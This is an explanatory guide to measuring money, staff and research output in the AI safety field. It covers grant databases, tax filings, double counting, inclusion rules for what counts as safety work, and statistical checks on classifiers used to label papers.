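# Tracking Funding and Talent Flows in AI Safety

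## What these trackers measure and who uses them

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Foundations, wealthy individuals, governments and AI companies fund it. The people who do it work at nonprofits, universities, government institutes and companies. No official body counts the money or the people. A *tracker* is any dataset or recurring estimate that fills part of this gap by describing the field's money, people or output. Individuals and small nonprofits produce most trackers.

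People usually consult a tracker to help them make a decision. A donor wants to know which organisations already have enough money and which are about to run out. Someone who runs a training programme needs to know whether employers will hire its graduates, and a policymaker planning a public research fund wants to know how much private money already goes to the same work. All of them need to know some version of how much money the field receives, how many people it employs, and whether those numbers are rising or falling.

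Government statistics do not supply these numbers, because governments sort research spending by discipline and programme. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (Stephen McAleese, 2023) looked for AI safety spending in American and British public budgets. The US National Science Foundation spends about $8 billion a year, including about $1 billion on computer science, but neither figure shows how much goes to safety. The foundation announced a $20 million safety programme for 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In Britain, a £117 million scheme for doctoral training in AI covers health, agriculture and defence as well as "responsible and trustworthy AI". McAleese estimated safety spending at AI companies from a guess at the size of each safety team and a typical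 salary.

### Basic concepts

A *stock* is an amount at one date, and a *flow* is movement over a period. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and also makes grants, had about 20 staff in October 2026 (a stock) after growing by 14 in six months (a flow). Subtracting one stock from another gives only the net flow. If three people left BlueDot during those months, it must have hired 17 to get from 6 to 20. The stock is also uncertain. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who funds the field, notes that BlueDot's website mentions a team of 20 but lists 18 people.

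Funding moves in stages, from a *pledge* (money promised) to an *award* (money formally granted) to a *disbursement* (money paid out). By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures Manifund takes from the publication Inside Philanthropy. A careless tracker could report any of these figures as what the foundation "gave", although the largest is about four times the smallest.

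Some awards are also never paid. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and others, withdrew a grant recommendation three days after publishing it. Other awards are paid but later returned. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, many recipients of grants from its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had to return money, so McAleese left the fund's later grants out of his total.

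In *regranting*, a funder gives money to an intermediary, which then grants it to others. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2022 income, and the fund made small grants to individuals and young projects. Anyone who adds the two funders' grants together therefore counts that money twice. This error, called *double counting*, can also occur when counting people and papers.

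Trackers count staff in *full-time equivalents* (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to a full-time job, such as two researchers who each work 20 hours a week. Trackers can also use FTEs to estimate how much of an organisation's staff works on AI safety when it does other work too, though this takes some guesswork. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, lists 37 staff. Manifund assumes that around half of the organisation works on AI safety and enters 18 FTEs.

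*Coverage* is the share of real cases that a source includes. Coefficient Giving's public grants database omits its $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026, so a total based only on that database is at least $160 million too low. *Reporting lag* is the delay between an event and its appearance in a source. The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded grants for 2026 more than doubled in the second half of October, from $0.3 million to $0.69 million, because seven grants from the first quarter were added to the database only then. The latest year in a chart of such records will therefore tend to look low, and an apparent fall in funding may be due entirely to reporting lag.

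A *proxy* is something countable that stands in for what we want to measure. Papers are a common proxy for research effort. Money is another, though a middling one. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives the example of a researcher who leaves a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI. The recorded cost of that researcher rises roughly tenfold, while the amount of research may barely change.

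### Kinds of source

Trackers draw on a handful of record types, and people created nearly all of them for some other purpose.

| Source | What it records directly | What the tracker's author must find out or guess |
|---|---|---|
| Grant databases | Awards a funder chooses to publish, with recipient, amount and date | When the money arrived; which grants the funder left out |
| Tax filings | A nonprofit's yearly income and spending, and often the grants it made | How much of it concerned AI safety |
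| Organisation lists | Names, often with a founding year and a staff estimate | How many of the staff work on safety |
| Job boards | Openings that employers advertise | Whether the employer hired anyone |
| Career profiles | Job titles and dates that people enter about themselves | What they actually do all day |
| Alumni surveys | What former trainees report, if they answer | What became of those who did not answer |
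| Paper indexes | Titles, authors and usually affiliations | The time and money behind each paper |

None of these sources defines what counts as AI safety, so a tracker needs an *inclusion rule*, a stated test for whether a grant, person, job or paper belongs to the field.

Some of the records are also less reliable than they look. On 1 November 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism's job board still listed a grants post that had closed to applications two days earlier, so a count made that day would include one opening too many. Labels that people choose for themselves cause a subtler problem. McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, in 2022 and more than 300 three years later. He reads the rise as evidence of growth, and it probably is, but it may also include people who were already doing the work and only recently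 adopted the label.

### How the trackers developed

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement to direct giving where it does the most good, published an early funding estimate in February 2017. It covered only organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. In 2014, few organisations besides two institutes fit that description. By 2016, more than fifty had such a programme, and their combined spending was estimated at about $6.6 million.

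*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* is still worth reading for its method, an attempt to date funding by when the work took place. Universities take months to release money to researchers, so for grants that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, awarded in 2015, it counted none of the value in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. It applied the same schedule to every grantee, so the yearly totals are more reliable than the individual entries. It was meant to show the community where its priorities had left gaps, including in strategy and policy work, whose funding had not kept up with the rest of the field.

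A month earlier, Vipul Naik had begun the Donations List Website, a database in which each row is one donation, with a page for each donor, each recipient and each pair of the two. Issa Rice, who helped Naik build the site, describes in *Donations List Website* using it to investigate how much Open Philanthropy money indirectly reached the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit. He looked for organisations that had received money from Open Philanthropy and given to the institute, then for individual donors to the institute whose employers depended on Open Philanthropy grants. A published total would not have been enough for this. One reader used the site to find out who ultimately paid for his own work.

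Rice acknowledged weaknesses, including an arbitrary updating schedule and cause labels worded inconsistently across entries. From October 2017 he also ran AI Watch, a companion site on people and organisations in AI safety, which the careers adviser 80,000 Hours later used for a headcount. *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* combined Naik's data with several funders' public databases to rank projects by how many donors with strong track records had backed them. The ranking measures trust among past donors but doesn't show whether a highly ranked project still needs money.

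Headcounts became prominent with McAleese, who published on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people in the field. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) listed organisations, estimated the number of researchers at each and arrived at a total of about 400. He counted them because he reasoned that an extra person or dollar does more good in a neglected area than in a crowded one, so the size of the field matters when deciding whether to join it. The funding overview followed in 2023, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put the headcount at about 1,100 full-time equivalents.

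Readers publicly helped correct these posts. One noticed that the 2025 list included Apart Research, a nonprofit research group, twice with different staff numbers, and McAleese removed the duplicate. Readers also kept repeating old figures. In March 2024, somebody asked what had become of the claim that only 400 people work in AI safety, which was by then being dated to 2020. In that discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese replied that his own figure of 400 was from 2022 and that growth of 28% a year would bring it to about 580, though he had derived that rate for technical researchers alone and was now applying it to everyone in the field.

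In August 2026 Manifund, a platform on which donors fund projects in public view, launched Trace, the largest attempt so far to put the field's grants in one place. According to *Announcing Trace* (2026), its builders kept running into the same questions in other projects, such as how much an organisation had raised and when, and found no existing list complete enough. Trace opened with more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. The grants date back to 2003 and total $2.8 billion. Programs collect most of the records from funders' websites, tax filings and similar sources. Where a funder publishes nothing, the builders enter their best guess and mark it as an estimate. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Manifund credits Naik's site as Trace's "spiritual predecessor".

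### Who relies on them now

The builders of trackers now have donors most in mind, because of Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. It has put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, it matches shares that employees give away by as much as three to one, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes. Nearly all of this money is still only pledged. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The charitable fund has announced no timetable for giving, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. Between the Thursday of the stock's debut and the following Monday, the estimated value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the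 match fell from $156 billion to $144 billion because the share price dropped.

Nobody knows how much of the charitable money from Anthropic's IPO will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that charities in fields from global health to animal welfare hope for a share. An AI safety group that hires staff because of the headlines is relying on money that has been pledged but not paid out.

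The public database grantmaking.ai, started in 2026, lists AI safety projects seeking funding. Its creators built it because they expected billions of dollars in new money, and they argue that new donors cannot see where to give. Outsiders cannot tell whether a project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to survive the next few months. Each funder has to gather the same information through private conversations, and each applicant has to answer the same questions repeatedly.

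Coefficient Giving finds most of its AI safety grants through its own research, the Astralis Foundation doesn't accept unsolicited requests, and the Swiss funder Macroscopic doesn't answer most of the proposals it receives. These funders share little of what they learn about who needs money. The grantmaking.ai team tested demand with a $1 million round that closed in July 2026. It drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received money, about $30,000 each on average. The reviewers liked far more small projects than the round could pay for. Some of the others may well have found money elsewhere, and a tracker should show whether they did.

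"Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," says Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects. A list of who already has money can keep two donors from unknowingly filling the same gap, but donors still have to judge who deserves more.

Training programmes and jobseekers rely on weaker evidence. *Hiring landscape in AI safety* describes the public evidence on hiring as scattered across forums, newsletters and personal blogs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviews about three years of that evidence, finds that the field produces plenty of young technical researchers but lacks senior people to supervise them. If that is right, programmes that keep admitting more beginners will leave more of them waiting for supervision. Policymakers often struggle to tell public money from private. The Alignment Project, a research fund of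 more than £27 million run by Britain's AI Security Institute, pools contributions from government, foundations and AI companies, and nobody has published how much each contributor gave.

Building an estimate starts with deciding what counts as AI safety, since every later number depends on that choice. The next step is to collect records of grants and other spending and add them up, counting each dollar once. People are harder to count than dollars. Staff lists show how many people work in the field, job advertisements give some indication of what employers want next, and career records show who moves between training, employers and other fields. Papers and their authors give a rough measure of output. All of these data are needed before anyone can join them in one dataset and ask whether more money has led to more researchers and more research.

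## Deciding what counts as AI safety

In 2026 Peter Chen and three colleagues published *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, a paper on training language models when people want incompatible things from them. The paper has the keyword "AI Safety" in a list of conference papers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. But its category is large language models, and its abstract is about unstable training and poor trade-offs. One tracker might count the paper and another leave it out without either being wrong, because their inclusion rules differ.

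### Four inclusion rules

The simplest rule counts everyone at an organisation known for safety work. It needs only a list of organisations, and McAleese's headcounts started from such lists. The rule includes people who work on other things, which is why Manifund counted only half of Longview's staff. It also leaves out everyone who does safety work elsewhere, which is a bigger problem. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count of papers at three large machine learning conferences, could link only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. An organisation rule would therefore miss about five in six safety papers today. It would also understate the field's growth, because the share it misses has grown.

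Classifying by activity means asking what a person does or a grant funds. This is closest to what a donor wants to know, but few records contain the answer, so somebody has to judge, using detailed instructions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) counts attacks that extract training data from a language model as safety, but privacy-preserving training as ethics. It counts work on resisting hostile inputs as safety if the target is a language model and as reliability if the target is a narrow vision model. Another careful person could classify this work differently.

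The same technique can also serve different purposes. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) excluded any paper whose stated motivation included no clear need for safe AI. But a motivation is easy to state, and safety concerns are part of the motivation for hundreds of papers, according to the forum post *You should go to ML conferences*. Silva had a language model score how central safety was to each paper, from side note to primary goal. Excluding papers that treated it as a side note reduced the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

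A self-label rule classifies people and their work by the labels they choose. The tracker's author doesn't have to judge what counts, but people use the labels differently. David Krueger, a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, recalls in *Alignment and safety part one* that his fellow director Yarin Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" one. Another researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Official categories can be too broad to help. *AI CV top conference paper distribution* (2026) lists a conference subject area that combines alignment and safety with fairness, privacy and "societal considerations".

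The remaining option is to judge the topic from text, usually a title and abstract or a grant description. Trace's AI-assigned cause labels are an example. This method can find work by people with no connection to the known organisations. The simplest version, a keyword search, also picks up unrelated work, because "alignment" can mean lining up two images and "bias" is a term in statistics. A language model can use the context, but its labels depend on the definition that someone writes into its instructions.

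### Narrow and broad definitions

The narrow definition of AI safety is preventing catastrophe from highly capable AI, especially from *misalignment*, where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its makers or of humanity. People who hold this view argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future if companies build agents that are much more intelligent than people and have goals that conflict with ours. In an interview that Silva quotes, the physicist Max Tegmark was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

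They also worry about dilution. Krueger says the community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 partly to gain legitimacy, by including problems such as self-driving cars that crash. Some people later popularised "existential safety" as a term for the original subject. Dilution is a practical problem for anyone tracking the field. McAleese counted researchers to judge how neglected the field was, and he could not judge that from a total that included everyone working to stop self-driving cars from crashing.

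Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy are harms, so work on them counts. They argue that nothing else explains what the field's accepted topics have in common. Philosophers who ask whether AI agents would seek power and engineers who detect anomalous inputs use different methods, but both want to reduce harm. They also make the practical argument that the boundary influences which experts policymakers consult and which projects get priority, so shutting out people who work on present harms will leave more of those harms in place.

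Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition, though wide, still excludes much research on who may legitimately hold power and on how AI could help people flourish, because neither is mainly about preventing harm.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reach a similar view from the published literature. They searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers traced from 11 influential ones. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates, and the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, an ordinary reliability problem. They fear that tying safety to extinction puts off people who want safe systems but doubt that AI could cause extinction. The fear may be justified, but the evidence is partly circular, since a search for "robust" will find many papers on robustness.

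Silva makes a moral objection to the narrow definition: it decides whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias.

Broad definitions of AI safety are common. *What is AI alignment?* (Jones, 2024), part of BlueDot's course material, describes safety as reducing expected harm from AI "in a very broad sense". Georgetown University researchers included any paper that experts in the subject would consider highly relevant, and estimated that safety made up 2% of AI research (reported by the news site Semafor in 2024).

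People who build a tracker should choose a definition of AI safety based on what their readers want to know. A donor worried about extinction has little use for a total that is mostly fairness research, and in Silva's data adding ethics to safety nearly triples the count. A ministry that wants to know who is working on AI harms of any kind needs the larger number. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is about what the field ought to be, and someone who accepts it can still publish separate subtotals so that each reader can add up the categories they care about.

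### Studies of the boundary with AI ethics

Most disputes over scope concern AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model judge whether each paper's main topic was safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by dividing its safety keyword matches by its total keyword matches. Papers scoring 1 were classed as "pure" safety, those scoring 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. By this measure, 44.6% of the papers were safety, 45.9% were ethics and 9.5% were mixed.

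This near-even split depends heavily on the word lists. "Human feedback", "testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, while "transparency" is an ethics keyword. A paper that the language model accepts as belonging to either field counts as pure safety if it contains at least one safety keyword and no ethics keywords.

Roytburg and Miller also found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, and they conclude that safety and ethics are separate communities. But their figures suggest that co-authorship would be a poor way for a tracker to decide who counts as a safety researcher. Within five co-authorship steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers are connected. The figure is 16.9% for pairs with one researcher from each field and only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

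Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, selected 3,555 papers by venue and organisation. The ethics papers, 1,775 in all, came from two specialist conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone, so they added the output of 35 labs and individual researchers to an earlier collection, for a total of 1,780 safety papers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. About 95.4% scored low on both.

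Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage. The scores cannot show that it is deliberate, because someone who studies the inner workings of a language model may have no reason to mention discrimination in hiring. Their list of topics common to both fields is more useful for tracking funding and talent. It includes interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), flawed benchmarks, governance, malicious use and methods for learning what people value. An inclusion rule should specify how to treat each topic, because careful raters are likely to disagree about them.

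Silva's much larger study covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. It deliberately defines safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, based on AI companies' own safety frameworks. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second version of the model then examined the 8,374 safety and ethics candidates more closely. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics, which had stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

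Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. Silva concludes that the field does not address harm to Black people, but acknowledges that this result is partly due to the definition, which classifies most work on social bias as ethics. A vocabulary check avoids that problem by including papers from both classes. Of the 254 papers about race, only 3 describe the racial harm in safety terms.

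The safety class also contains less work on catastrophe than its definition suggests. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 72% of it. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together account for 28 papers. Some work on these subjects appears only in preprints and blog posts, which the study leaves out.

Silva also matched 4,317 papers to Roytburg and Miller's data, which shows how different definitions classify the same papers. Silva's model gives the same label to 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller label ethics, but to only 27.3% (about 510) of the 1,882 they label safety. It puts most of the others in reliability or general machine learning. The studies cover somewhat different conferences and years, which explains some of the mismatch. Even so, trackers with similar safety totals, such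 as these studies' 2,874 and 2,182, may be counting mostly different work.

### How changing labels distort a trend

A tracker that selects public bodies by the word "safety" in their names would show two governments leaving the field within four months in 2025, although both institutes continued under new names. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change". In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under a plan set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The centre remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee.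 A taskforce on national security risks that started under the old name kept growing and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

Both institutes also announced changes in focus along with their new names. The British announcement added a team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias. The American centre would concentrate on what Lutnick called "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). Both bodies still do work that fits a narrow definition of AI safety. Applying a broad definition would require checking whether their work on bias had stopped, or had ever been a large part of what they did.

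The meanings of technical terms also change. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger describes how alignment went from a niche worry to a practical problem with GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could do many tasks but did not follow instructions. Alignment techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give more of the answers people prefer, turned it into a product people could use without clever prompting. Researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want, which covers a great deal of ordinary engineering.

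PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) counts 503 papers on alignment, RLHF or similar methods at one machine learning conference, or 22.3% of the conference's papers on language models. A tracker that classed all work on human feedback as safety in 2019 and never revisited the decision would report a boom that partly reflected companies and universities improving chatbots. Dropping the topic halfway through the series would produce an equally artificial slump. Even under Silva's definition, 398 of the 2,182 safety papers are on alignment training, so excluding them would cut the total by 18%.

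The best way to keep years comparable is to apply one rule to all of them and recount the old years whenever the rule changes. Each organisation needs an identifier that stays the same if its name changes. A chart can also show the series with and without alignment training. Even under a constant rule, the mix of work being counted can change. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025.

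### Testing a classifier

A volunteer, a keyword list and a language model will all make mistakes in applying a rule, and the same test works for each. People label a random sample of records by hand, without seeing the classifier's answers, and then compare the two sets of labels. *Precision* is the share of records marked as safety that really are safety. *Recall*, or *sensitivity*, is the share of real safety records that the classifier found. *Specificity* is the share of non-safety records that it correctly left out.

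People make mistakes too, so at least two should label the sample independently. Simple agreement between them is misleading when a category is rare. Two raters who each mark 4% of papers as safety at random will agree 92% of the time, because both say no to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the two raters agreed on 95% of papers, kappa would be only 0.35.

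Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their language model's scores with their own and found a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons justified, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures therefore partly measure how persuasive the reasons were.

Silva compared the study's model with one from another family. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics in 98% of cases, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed on whether the concern was central enough to count in 85% of cases, with a kappa of only 0.46. Kappa can fall sharply when one answer dominates, and Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this, was 0.79. One author then labelled only the papers on which the models disagreed, so mistakes that both models made remain undetected.

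### Correcting a measured share

Known error rates make it possible to correct a measured share. A classifier marks some real safety papers and, by mistake, some others. If the true share is t, the measured share p is:

p = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives:

true share = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect disease tests. For example, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* classes 4.2% of papers as safety. If that classification has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the true share is (0.042 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.032 / 0.89, or about 3.6%.

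Out of 10,000 papers, roughly 360 would be about safety. The classifier would find 324 of them and miss 36. It would correctly exclude 99% of the other 9,640 papers but wrongly mark the remaining 96 as safety papers. Nearly a quarter of the 420 papers it marked would therefore not belong.

| Assumed specificity | True share if the measured share is 4.2% and sensitivity is 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.7% |
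| 0.99 | 3.6% |
| 0.98 | 2.5% |
| 0.97 | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | Below zero, so impossible |

Reducing specificity from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers the estimated share of AI safety papers by 1.1 percentage points, while reducing sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 raises it by less than half a point. False positives have such a large effect because they come from the 96% of papers that are about something else.

Measuring specificity this precisely requires labelling many papers. A random sample of 500 would contain about 18 safety papers and 482 others. If the classifier wrongly marked five of those 482 as safety papers, its true false-positive rate could be from roughly 0.4% to 2.4%, which puts the corrected share of safety papers between about 2% and 4.2%. With 18 safety papers, a single miss changes the measured sensitivity by almost six percentage points. It is more efficient to sample separately from the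 papers the classifier marked and those it did not, then weight the results to represent the whole collection. Silva used this method to compare the two models.

Data from 2019 suggest that the classifier's specificity is higher than 0.99. The conference count marked only 9 of that year's 2,701 papers as safety, whereas a specificity of 0.99 would have produced about 27 false positives. Even if all nine were false positives, specificity that year was about 0.997. Applying that figure to the whole period, with sensitivity still at 0.90, gives a true share of about 4.3%, compared with 3.6% at a specificity of 0.99. But the classifier may do worse on recent papers, since many more of them are borderline.

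The test sample also has to resemble the full collection. Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword filter on 225 hand-labelled papers, 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. It caught 90.67% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41.3% (a specificity of 0.587). That rate cannot hold in the full collection, where the safety and ethics keywords together flagged only 11.6% of papers. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a negative share.

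Roytburg and Miller added the language model because of those false positives, and its decisions on 120 papers matched one human rater's 91% of the time and another's 94%. But all 120 papers had already passed the keyword search, so the check could not measure how many safety papers the keywords had missed. The 90.67% is probably also too high, because the safety papers in that test came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords.

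## Collecting records of grants and other spending

A usable grant record lists the funder, the recipient, the amount, the date and the work funded, and shows whether the funder has promised, awarded or paid the money. No single source has all of this for the whole field. Compilers usually start with the databases that large funders publish, which are free and easy to copy, then turn to tax filings, government records and recipients' own announcements.

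### Funders' own databases

Coefficient Giving gives the most, so its records are the obvious place to start. Each of its funds has a database containing "the vast majority" of the fund's grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. An earlier database covering all its causes had five fields: title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. The entry for an $8,500 grant to an individual has the person's name in the title and nothing in the organisation field, so a program that groups grants by organisation could omit it. Until mid-2025, most grants also had a page summarising the grantee's work. Without those pages, it is harder to judge whether a recent grant counts as AI safety.

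For 2026, the 1 November edition of Manifund's bulletin lists 75 grants worth $240.6 million in Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 13 worth $46.3 million in its GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund, a total of about $287 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August alone, more than the databases showed for the year so far. The missing grants include the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

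Old entries can change too. The GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to about $85 million in two weeks in September 2026, apparently because Coefficient moved some grants to another year or category. A compiler who saves a dated copy at each visit can at least detect such changes.

EA Funds ran the Long-Term Future Fund until August 2026 and now runs its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It publishes a grants database that gives the grantee, the amount and a short project summary. The database lists 700 Long-Term Future Fund grants worth $30.6 million, while EA Funds' payout chart shows 823 worth $35.5 million. The gap varies a lot by year. The two sources match for 2025, at 20 grants and $1,156,340, but for 2026 the database has 13 grants worth $0.69 million and the chart has 18 worth $1.52 million. On 1 November, the database had no grants from after the second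 quarter and none from the new fund.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a table after each round. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the funder, the organisation, the amount that each group of evaluators favoured, the total, the charity that will receive the money and the purpose. The total can overstate or understate an organisation's funding. Of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, $9.71 million was in *matching pledges*, which the funder pays only if other donors give as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's total of $1,607,000 includes $215,000 from an early award, called a speculation grant, and $1,392,000 that depended on outside donors. The Center for AI Safety's total is $289,000, although its speculation grant alone was $433,911.

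The table has no field for cause either. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside analysis, put about $29 million of the 2025 recommendations under AI and $2.5 million under biosecurity. The rest went to other subjects, including fertility and forecasting. The amounts aren't final when the fund announces them. In 2026 the main round's total fell from $64.58 million to $63.13 million in the first two weeks.

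Manifund's platform has some of the most detailed records because its donors and applicants act in public. Its entry for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, lists $135,000 from four regrantors (people who choose grants on behalf of other donors), along with some of their reasons. But the platform is small, with about $7 million in donations in the first ten months of 2026, and some funders use it for only part of their giving. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors for urgent projects, made 17 grants worth $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, out of an estimated $15 million in total.

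The headline total on a funder's website can differ from the total of its listed grants. On 1 November 2026, BlueDot reported 1,181 "rapid grants" worth about $3.5 million, but its public list had only 851 entries, worth $2.09 million. The headline is an undated running total, so anyone who wants yearly figures has to record it regularly and subtract earlier totals from later ones.

### Tax filings and fiscal sponsors

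US nonprofits report their finances to the tax authorities each year on Form 990, and private foundations use a version called Form 990-PF. These forms cover American funders that don't publish their own lists of grants. Candid, a nonprofit, uses the forms and funders' own reports to collect data on about three million grants a year.

Candid's *Grants data fact sheet* says that grants taken from the forms usually have little descriptive text, and that when the text is too vague to classify, Candid gives the grant the subject of its recipient. A vaguely described grant for alignment research at a university might therefore be filed under higher education, where a search for AI would miss it.

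The forms can also take six months to two years after filing to reach Candid, which considers its US data for a given year complete about two years after that year ends. On that schedule, its data on 2025 giving will not be complete until around the end of 2027. Its data from other countries depends mostly on what funders choose to report, and Candid cannot say what share of those countries' grants it has. This is a serious gap for AI safety, since Macroscopic is Swiss, Astralis has British and Swedish entities, and the new GTR AI Safety Fund, which has €50 million to give over three to seven years, is German.

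Most amounts in Candid's data are sums paid during the year, whereas funders' own databases often show the whole award. Coefficient's three-year, $25.6 million grant to BlueDot might appear as one entry for 2025 in the funder's list and as three smaller payments in tax filings. Anyone who uses one source to fill gaps in the other should record whether each row shows a year's payment or a whole award. Candid avoids entering a grant twice by replacing the tax data for a year with the funder's complete list for that year.

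Tax filings list the organisation that legally received the money, which is often not the one doing the work. Many AI safety projects have no legal body, so they use a *fiscal sponsor*, an established charity that receives and administers money on a project's behalf. Unlike a regranter, a sponsor does not choose which projects to fund. For example, a US foundation that supported AI Safety Camp, a training programme, through its sponsor would report a grant to the charity Ashgro.

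The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the names of both the project and the charity that receives the money. In 2025 Ashgro was the receiving charity for seven recommendations worth about $1.3 million, and for half of an eighth. Recommendations payable to the research group Rethink Priorities came to $1.09 million, but only $194,000 was for its own teams. Another $572,000 was for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and $325,000 was for the Centre for AI Security and Access. A tracker that recorded only the legal recipient would show more than five times the correct amount for Rethink Priorities and nothing for the two projects.

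It is safest to keep the project and the sponsoring charity that receives the grant in separate fields. Sponsors sometimes change between the recommendation and the payment, and the tracker can then update the sponsor field without creating what looks like a new organisation.

### Government awards

Public research funders tend to describe their awards better than foundations do in tax filings. The US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation both have searchable databases that list each award's institution, lead researcher, dates, amount and abstract. Finding the AI safety awards requires classifying the abstracts, which introduces errors.

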